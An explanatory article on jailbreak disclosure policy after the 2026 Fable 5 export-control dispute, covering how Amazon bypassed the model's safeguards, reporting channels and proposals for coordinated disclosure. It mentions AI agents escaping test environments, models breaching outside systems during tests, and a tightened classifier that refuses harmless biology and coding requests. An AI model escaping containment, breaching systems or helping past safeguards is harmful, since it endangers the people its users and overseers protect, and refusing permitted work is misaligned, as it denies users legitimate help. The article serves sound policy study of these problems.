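# Sharing jailbreak and misuse information with governments, and a common security standard for AI developers

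## What did Anthropic promise the US government, and what led to it?

Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude AI models, is one of a few frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. On 30 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce lifted export controls it had placed on two of Anthropic's models eighteen days earlier. On the same day Anthropic published four promises to the US government: to give officials early access to new models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to put staff and computing power into joint research, and to work toward a shared security standard for the industry. These commitments are voluntary, meaning that no statute obliges a company to make or keep them.

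Safeguards are the measures developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, they monitor accounts, and they run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these safeguards. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behaviour, but a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours.

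Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, so Anthropic sets its own to block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Anthropic post that contains the four promises, calls this over-blocking a "safety margin". A jailbreak that reaches only into the margin gives the user something the developer blocked only as a precaution. Much of the June dispute was about whether one particular jailbreak reached only that far.

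A misuse pattern is repeated behaviour by one or more users that shows an attempt to use a model for harm. This differs from a jailbreak, which involves a flaw in the model rather than the behaviour of its users. Misuse does not require a jailbreak, and a researcher can find a jailbreak without harming anyone. Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or misusing systems, how, and why.

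### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company gave it to 12 launch partners, technology and financial firms whose systems ran critical infrastructure, and then to about 40 more companies. Under this programme, called Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and repair the flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

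The same capabilities prompted the White House to act. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) cited the risk that AI systems can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and run complex cyber operations with minimal human input. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, reported that the text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, but one change mattered a good deal to developers. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. The other notable change added the Secretary of Commerce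 to the consultations.

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to strengthen the cyber defences of federal systems and to form a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework under which developers could offer the most capable ones for testing. Under a separate clause, that part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of AI models.

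Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models anyway. This did not formally contradict the order, because the department relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But a developer reading the order on 2 June would hardly have expected the requirement.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to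 break Fable 5's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that same week and found a way past its safeguards. With the safeguards out of the way, Fable 5 found a number of flaws in software and wrote a working demonstration of an attack on one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic, broadly in line with standard practice for reporting security flaws. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried him.

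On Friday 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Herrera and Nolan report a deadline of 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat the transfer of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

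Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but by the next day the talks were deadlocked. The deadlock ended on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

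### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not make clear what had worried the government. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, says he gave no basis for the restrictions. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the same letter, says he named a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick named the kind of harm that the statute covers but left out the evidence for it. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specific details.

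*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises a fuller account that David Sacks, a presidential adviser on science and technology, posted on social media the next day. Sacks said that only the guardrails on Fable 5 separated a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos, and that a trusted partner had shown a way to bypass them. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious.

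Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had not refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Administration officials answered that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, had released the model anyway and had failed to "honor" the new executive order. The complaint about the order is hard to credit, because agencies had until the start of August to design the testing framework, and in early June there was no procedure for Anthropic to follow. Anthropic did know a jailbreak was possible, since it had said at launch that it could probably not make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, but if that were a reason to withhold a model, no developer could release one.

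Anthropic had better evidence on the technical question. It ran the tasks from the Amazon report on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

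Anthropic has a stake in these tests of its own product, so outside views matter. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the model's behaviour in the paper as ordinary defensive work of the most valuable kind. She argued that no one could meaningfully fix it, because any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. More than 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process in future. *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they called the Mythos models "quite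 good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good".

The number of signatures should not count for too much. Moussouris wrote that her fellow signatories had not read the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. The others could vouch only for their daily experience with other models, which does support Anthropic's comparison. Her review also carried little weight with the government. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that officials saw the expert Anthropic had enlisted as a partisan. Nobody trusted by both sides had examined the finding in public.

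Anthropic also focused on what had got past the safeguards, which was little. Officials worried about the extensive capabilities the safeguards were still blocking, and whether someone more determined than Amazon's researchers could get further. Tests on weaker models are a good way to assess what had already got through, but they cannot show that the same method would fail on harder targets. An attacker also may not need a universal jailbreak if a narrow one, or several used in turn, would do the job.

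The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, describe earlier friction over who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The firm named in press accounts denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off the firm's access when asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 was released. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak.

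Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, later defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he told members that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models. He confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that the law required none. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, it seems at odds with the decision to restrict the model.

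Export control specialists doubted the legal basis, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some restrictions on frontier models might be warranted, but told CyberScoop that such decisions needed "clear rules and consistent standards" (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

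### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was minor but trained a new safety classifier to stop it. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

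The 99% figure covers one technique in Anthropic's own tests and does not show how Fable 5 would perform against the next one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic admitted this but did not give the number of false alarms in its announcement, so readers cannot tell how much ordinary use the company sacrificed to reach 99%.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* records that users complained within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make the model less useful for defence, and after the return she wrote of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". She was wrong that nobody could block the behaviour, but she seems to have been at least partly right that blocking it would weaken the model for defenders.

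### The four promises

Anthropic described its promises as a mix of work already under way and new proposals. By then, it had been testing models with US government partners before release for nearly two years. It had also spent ten weeks in discussions with the government as officials developed the approach behind the June order. The table separates what Anthropic promised to do from what its wording leaves undecided.

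| Promise | What Anthropic undertook to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Give government partners new models and their safeguards before broad release, so that the partners can test both; assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators | Which models "materially advance the capability frontier"; how early access begins; what follows if a test goes badly |
| Information sharing | Investigate and triage jailbreaks and misuse patterns and notify the government; share the new safeguards for independent testing; provide threat intelligence reports before publication; take part in the order's clearinghouse | Which findings are "significant"; how fast "quickly" is; who the "appropriate government counterparts" are; how far ahead of publication the reports will arrive |
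| Joint research | Create dedicated teams for shared government priorities; supply computing power for government testing and research; lend expertise in safety and red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) | The size of the teams; the amount of computing power that counts as "significant"; the choice of projects |
| A common industry bar | Work with government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation; contribute tests, tools and best practices | The content of the standard; who would set it; when it would be ready |

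The promise on information sharing has the firmest clauses. An official can check whether Anthropic provided a new safeguard for testing, shared a threat report before the public saw it, and joined the clearinghouse. The duty to notify is much harder to check, because Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. Anthropic rated the Amazon finding, which led to the promises, as minor. Read literally, the promise doesn't cover minor jailbreaks, so it might not have required Anthropic to report that finding.

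Anthropic may not intend such a narrow reading. It has begun to draft a common severity rating with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and that rating could eventually give "significant" a fixed meaning. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic did not name OpenAI, its closest rival, in that group, though it invited other developers to join.

None of the four promises includes an end date, a sum of money or a penalty. Anthropic also did not say which parts were new. Some must be new. The clearinghouse, for example, did not exist before the June order. Anthropic promised "expanded" access for early testing but did not describe the access it had already provided, so outsiders cannot measure the expansion.

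### Were the promises a condition for lifting the controls?

According to The New York Times, which saw Lutnick's letter of 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks in the models, to help officials draw up protocols and standards that would also cover its later models, and to report "any malicious activity" (Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to "reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed. Reuters also saw the letter, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) draws on its account to report the same three commitments and the same warning that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

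Anthropic made its promise about protocols before the final letter. Lutnick cited it on 26 June when he released Mythos 5 to selected institutions, as quotations in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) show. Officials had wanted such a procedure for future cases as well as a fix for the flaw, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Investor.bg (2026) carried in Bulgarian. The Journal called the outcome an agreement, while Anthropic's own post refers to "commitments" but does not describe them as terms of a settlement.

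The commitments in the letter only partly match Anthropic's published promises. The letter's work on protocols and standards corresponds to the public promise of a common industry standard, and perhaps to the promise of early access. Press summaries of the letter don't mention computing power, research teams or advance copies of threat reports, so Anthropic may have offered those voluntarily. The letter appears to require more reporting than Anthropic publicly promised. Reporters paraphrased it as covering "any malicious activity", which is far broader than "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns", and a developer with hundreds of millions of users sees malicious activity every day. The letter itself may be narrower than the paraphrase. If it isn't, Anthropic could fully keep its public promise and still fall short of what Lutnick believed he had obtained.

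The promises are voluntary in that no statute requires them, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just shown it could take the company's best products off the market. Kessler told Congress that other developers had now seen the "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path laid out in the June order. Relations with Anthropic improved. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reported that by 2 September Lutnick was describing the company as "back on the right side".

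### The 2023 precedent

Three years earlier, in 2023, Anthropic and several other leading AI companies had accepted similar voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Under the second item, they agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards", meaning jailbreaks. They also agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, where they could also share news of emerging threats, and to engage closely with governments "as appropriate". Anthropic's 2026 wording still includes the vague qualifier "appropriate", but it is more direct because the company itself commits to notifying the government and giving it specific things, including new safeguards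 and unpublished threat reports.

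## How does news of a jailbreak reach those who need it?

In June 2026, the White House learned of Amazon's jailbreak only through a call about something else. The government had no settled procedure for receiving such news.

Decades ago, the software industry developed coordinated disclosure, in which a person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and the finder then publishes. When a flaw affects several vendors, a neutral coordinator can contact all of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has done this since 1988. Under the older norms, they write, finders kept quiet for a few months but could still warn other affected companies privately in the meantime, and no vendor could keep a finding secret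 permanently.

A jailbreak report follows a similar path. The finder tells the developer, who confirms the jailbreak and fixes it, and the news then has to reach the government, other developers and eventually the public. A short summary is enough to warn an official that a problem exists, but anyone who wants to confirm the jailbreak needs the full prompts, and anyone who wants to check the fix needs access to the new safeguard. Attackers would also want the full prompts, so sharing them always carries some risk.

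### Reporting to the developer

The options for reporting a jailbreak depend on which company made the model and what kind of harm the jailbreak enables. The table lists the channels open in August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bounty programme pays outsiders for the flaws they report.

| Channel | Who may report | What the finder accepts | Whom else the finder may tell |
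|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Fable 5, on the reporting platform HackerOne | Anyone, without payment | Coordinating the date of publication with Anthropic | Other affected developers; the public, once the date is settled |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for CBRN jailbreaks | Researchers whom the company accepts | A non-disclosure agreement | Nobody outside the programme without the company's consent |
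| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nobody, because their disclosure programmes exclude jailbreaks; Google points to feedback buttons and SpaceXAI to an email address | No special agreement | Anyone, though publishing before a fix would help attackers |

Both authors know these channels as people who look for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS Research, an AI safety non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks in several model families. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Their organisations might benefit from better-funded reporting. Much of their evidence is their own experience, but they quote the programmes' terms directly.

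Those terms are strict. Anthropic's CBRN programme forbids participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". Under OpenAI's, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a finder should keep quiet while a jailbreak still works. They object that the silence has no end date, and that the agreements do not clearly allow a finder to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The prompts may still work elsewhere after a repair, which is a reason to keep them secret, but it hardly justifies forbidding a general description or a private warning to the other company.

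The US government gives software vendors different advice. In July 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four allied authorities published a guide to disclosure programmes. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), the guide advises vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, to acknowledge reports ideally within two or three business days, and to offer a safe harbour, a promise that researchers who act in good faith will not face legal penalties. Anthropic's cyber programme comes much closer to following this advice than either company's CBRN programme does, although the guide concerns ordinary software flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the cyber channel more because of the pressure it came under in June than because of the severity of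 the risk.

Someone who finds a jailbreak but doesn't join a programme may also be taking a legal risk. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and a safe harbour written for ordinary security research may not cover work on a subject the programme excludes.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It says such a programme is the wrong tool because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies on reporting tools inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as unlawful. Neither form has room to explain how the jailbreak works, and users get no promise that anyone will act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks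 based on a few examples.

Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about three weeks of Amazon's report, so a specific report can lead to a quick repair. But reducing the classifier's false alarms may well take the long effort Google describes, and even a slow repair can't start until someone at the company reads the report.

SpaceXAI provides an address for reporting problems with its models. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have read the message and acted on it without telling him, but he had no way of knowing.

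Opening a channel for jailbreak reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them. Google has extensive programmes for ordinary software flaws, and AI tools have made it much easier to write a plausible report. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source programme after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. An open jailbreak channel could have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree, because someone has to rerun the prompts and judge whether the answers are actually dangerous.

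CISA's own reporting channels also failed in 2026. A researcher at the security firm GitGuardian found internal CISA access keys in a public code repository and sent nine emails that nobody answered. CISA learned of the leak on 15 May, when a reporter asked about it, and later admitted that its channels "were not well defined". Its July guide therefore advises vendors to keep flaw reports apart from customer support, where staff may overlook them. By that standard, a thumbs-down button is poorly suited to reports about chemical weapons.

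### Confirmation and repair

Once a report reaches the right team, the developer reruns the prompts and decides whether the jailbreak is real, how serious it is and how soon to fix it. OpenAI and Anthropic grade CBRN submissions against scales that the finder can't see. Gleave writes that developers listen to FAR.AI but contest how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. An unknown researcher can expect less cooperation than FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at most of the large developers.

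The repair is usually further training or a new safety classifier. A company that runs its model on its own servers can apply the change for all users at once, which software vendors often cannot do. No one can recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. Even on a company's own servers, a repair may stop the reported prompts but miss close variants. The person who found the jailbreak is well placed to notice this, but has no right to test the new safeguard before release. Anthropic's promise to let government partners test its new safeguards would add an independent check at this stage, at least for the jailbreaks it tells them about.

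### Telling other developers

Safeguards vary widely between companies, so an attacker refused by one model can try another. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks assembled from publicly documented techniques against each of four leading models, in five areas of serious harm (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if the attack succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Across all its testing, it found 448 universal jailbreaks in SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

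The two models that resisted the jailbreaks come from the two companies that take jailbreak reports from outsiders. This is weak evidence that the reports helped, since a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to run a bounty programme. The techniques in the test were all already public, so Google and SpaceXAI didn't need a private warning to defend against them. Better reporting helps most with new jailbreaks, and only if the developer is willing to act on the reports.

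Developers pass such warnings to each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its members have a voluntary agreement to share sensitive information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes the first year. The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions. This category includes jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
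- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share information about who the attackers may be and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Only firms that have signed the agreement may receive the information. The FMF said it plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments "as needed". It reports that members have shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer. It has also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes.

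This is good evidence that members use the agreement, but weak evidence that it works well. The FMF doesn't say how many jailbreaks were shared, which firms supplied them, how quickly they did so, or how often a recipient found that its own model was affected and fixed it. Everything in the update could be true even if one company contributed nearly all the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to publish how much they use the channel, which they could do without revealing any prompts.

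The agreement softens the effect of the closed bounty programmes. A non-disclosure agreement stops the finder from sharing a jailbreak, but the developer that receives the report can still choose to pass it on to other members. Google DeepMind might therefore receive from a competitor a jailbreak that it would not have accepted from the finder. However, the developer must first suspect that the jailbreak affects other models, and a finder who already knows this may not be allowed to tell those models' developers.

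### Telling the government

A developer can notify the US government of a jailbreak through the staff it already works with on pre-release tests at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. A researcher without such contacts has no comparable route.

Section 2(d) of the 2 June executive order appears to provide a channel for this news. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that it launched on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly. A White House official said it would stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws and would have government and industry engineers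 decide which to fix first. The White House declined to name the companies taking part.

The White House says Gold Eagle has begun collecting information from several industries, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. In August CISA launched software of the same name that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports open a case on VINCE, the platform CISA uses for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

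Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which flaws to patch first. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Warner had objected, the day after Trump signed the order, that a purely voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety.

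The more basic problem for jailbreaks is that the clearinghouse's mandate in Section 2(d) covers flaws in software, including those that AI models find, but doesn't mention flaws in the models' own safeguards. If Amazon had sent its June report to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse could have helped repair the programs in which Fable 5 had found weaknesses, but the order gives it no instructions for handling the jailbreak itself. Officials may read their mandate more broadly, but Anthropic's promise to join the clearinghouse does not by itself create a route for reporting jailbreaks.

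A second set of federal instructions followed in the autumn. By then Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", ExecutiveGov reports, and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. After a summer in which several developers admitted that their AI agents had escaped from test environments, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) focused on AI agents that act outside their instructions. (NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISSI.)

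The last three practices deal with reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says that a developer should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target, and give their response teams timelines and transcripts. The developer should also meet its legal reporting duties and then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center what the agent did and why, even if the incident was a near miss. Finally, it should inform the public where appropriate, and The Vanguard USA adds that it should do so as early as feasible.

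These practices probably don't apply to jailbreaks, although they specify whom to notify and what to send, which is more than anyone has published for jailbreaks. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions, and they treat an action that results from an attacker's prompt as instructed. The practices are also mainly for companies that are training or evaluating agents, whereas outsiders find most of their jailbreaks in models already on the market.

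NIST may issue guidance on misuse later. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November that lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

### Publication

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw after the vendor has repaired it, so that others can learn from it and see how the vendor handled it. For a jailbreak, this would normally mean publishing a general description without the prompts. The finder and the developer have to agree on a date, and in the closed programmes the developer can refuse.

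Google, by contrast, will automatically publish some reports of ordinary flaws. The rule covers reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, and Google will wait at least 30 days after the repair before publishing them. Finders can stay anonymous and suggest cuts to their reports. Under a similar rule for jailbreaks, reports would need heavier editing, but developers could no longer keep a repaired flaw secret indefinitely.

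Even when every affected company knows about a problem, the public may hear about it late and piecemeal. In late July 2026, the testing firm Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests, a different kind of failure from a jailbreak. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the four companies disclosed the breaches separately and that Google went last. Those directly harmed by such incidents can wait even longer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company writes that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach.

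### An invented case: one jailbreak, three companies

The following case is invented. In November 2026 a university researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets help with biological weapons from models made by three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder runs a closed bounty programme for biology and has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks. Birch excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. Alder and Birch belong to the FMF, but Cedar doesn't and offers only an email address.

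The researcher applies to Alder's programme, signs the non-disclosure agreement and hands over the full prompts. Alder confirms the jailbreak and trains a new classifier within three weeks. If Alder rates the finding as significant, it sends CAISSI a summary and lets the centre test the classifier. Otherwise, CAISSI may hear nothing. Birch learns of the jailbreak if Alder decides to share it through the FMF.

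Cedar probably doesn't learn of the jailbreak. It is outside the FMF, and the researcher can't safely warn it without Alder's consent. CAISSI could pass on a warning if it had one, but no published procedure requires it to. Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, and the October practices deal with agents that act without instructions. The public isn't told either. An attacker who discovers the same jailbreak can no longer use it on Alder's model but can still use it on Cedar's.

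Suppose the researcher refuses to sign. She can write to all three companies, but Alder has no other formal channel for biology, Birch offers a feedback button and Cedar may send an automated reply. Posting the jailbreak on social media would reach all three companies, but also every attacker who follows the subject. Her best option may be FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers from six American universities released in July 2026. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's coordination process. CERT/CC could then contact all three companies, but FLARE-AI is at an early stage and the companies don't have to answer.

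If the same jailbreak got models to help with cyberattacks, and Alder had an open programme like Anthropic's, the researcher could report it to Alder without signing anything and warn Birch and Cedar the same afternoon. She could publish a description once she and Alder had agreed on a date. Cedar might still ignore her warning.

### Proposals for a central intake

People were proposing remedies for the gaps seen in this case before most of the current channels existed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress appoint a coordinator inside the US government. Developers and independent researchers would report dangerous new abilities in AI models to this coordinator, which would pass the important reports to "defenders", the agencies able to act on them. In one example, a developer finds a strong hacking ability in a model before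 release, and the government and developers use it to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos in April 2026, although it chose the partners itself.

Their scheme concerns what a model can do, but some of its recommendations apply easily to jailbreak reports, which concern who can get the model to do it. They warned that vague definitions could lead companies to report too much and overwhelm the coordinator. They also asked developers to set up clear intake procedures for independent researchers. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic have done so for jailbreaks, and only in part.

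The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responded to the Fable 5 dispute with *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for jailbreaks. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then rate the danger, inform the rest of the government and authorise publication in whatever form carried the least risk. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

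Testing each jailbreak on many models would address the biggest failure in the invented case. Alder has little reason to check whether Cedar's model has the same weakness, but a central office could check and warn Cedar. The test results would also have given officials in June better evidence than rival accounts of a report few of them had seen.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would rather have an independent organisation do the work. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade jailbreaks on one published scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund the developers supply, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Since building such an organisation will take time, they ask developers to make some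 changes now. Non-disclosure agreements should cover prompts and harmful answers, but let finders describe the jailbreak in general terms after it is fixed and warn governments and other affected companies. Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover both CBRN and cyber jailbreaks. Developers should also publish how they judge severity.

The choice between a government office and an independent one depends largely on whom developers and researchers would trust with a working jailbreak. CAISSI has technical staff and experience testing frontier models. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, which took Fable 5 off the market over a single report, so a developer that sends in a jailbreak could give the department grounds for another restriction. The NSA's involvement may also put off researchers, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones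 and might want to keep a jailbreak secret for its own use.

An independent organisation would avoid those conflicts but would have little power. CERT/CC has always had the same weakness, but a software vendor that ignores it knows the flaw will eventually become public. A coordinator could not responsibly publish prompts that still get a model to help with biological weapons. It could announce that a named company's model had an unrepaired jailbreak, but this would tell attackers which model to target as well as embarrass the company.

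## How do developers and governments decide which jailbreaks are urgent?

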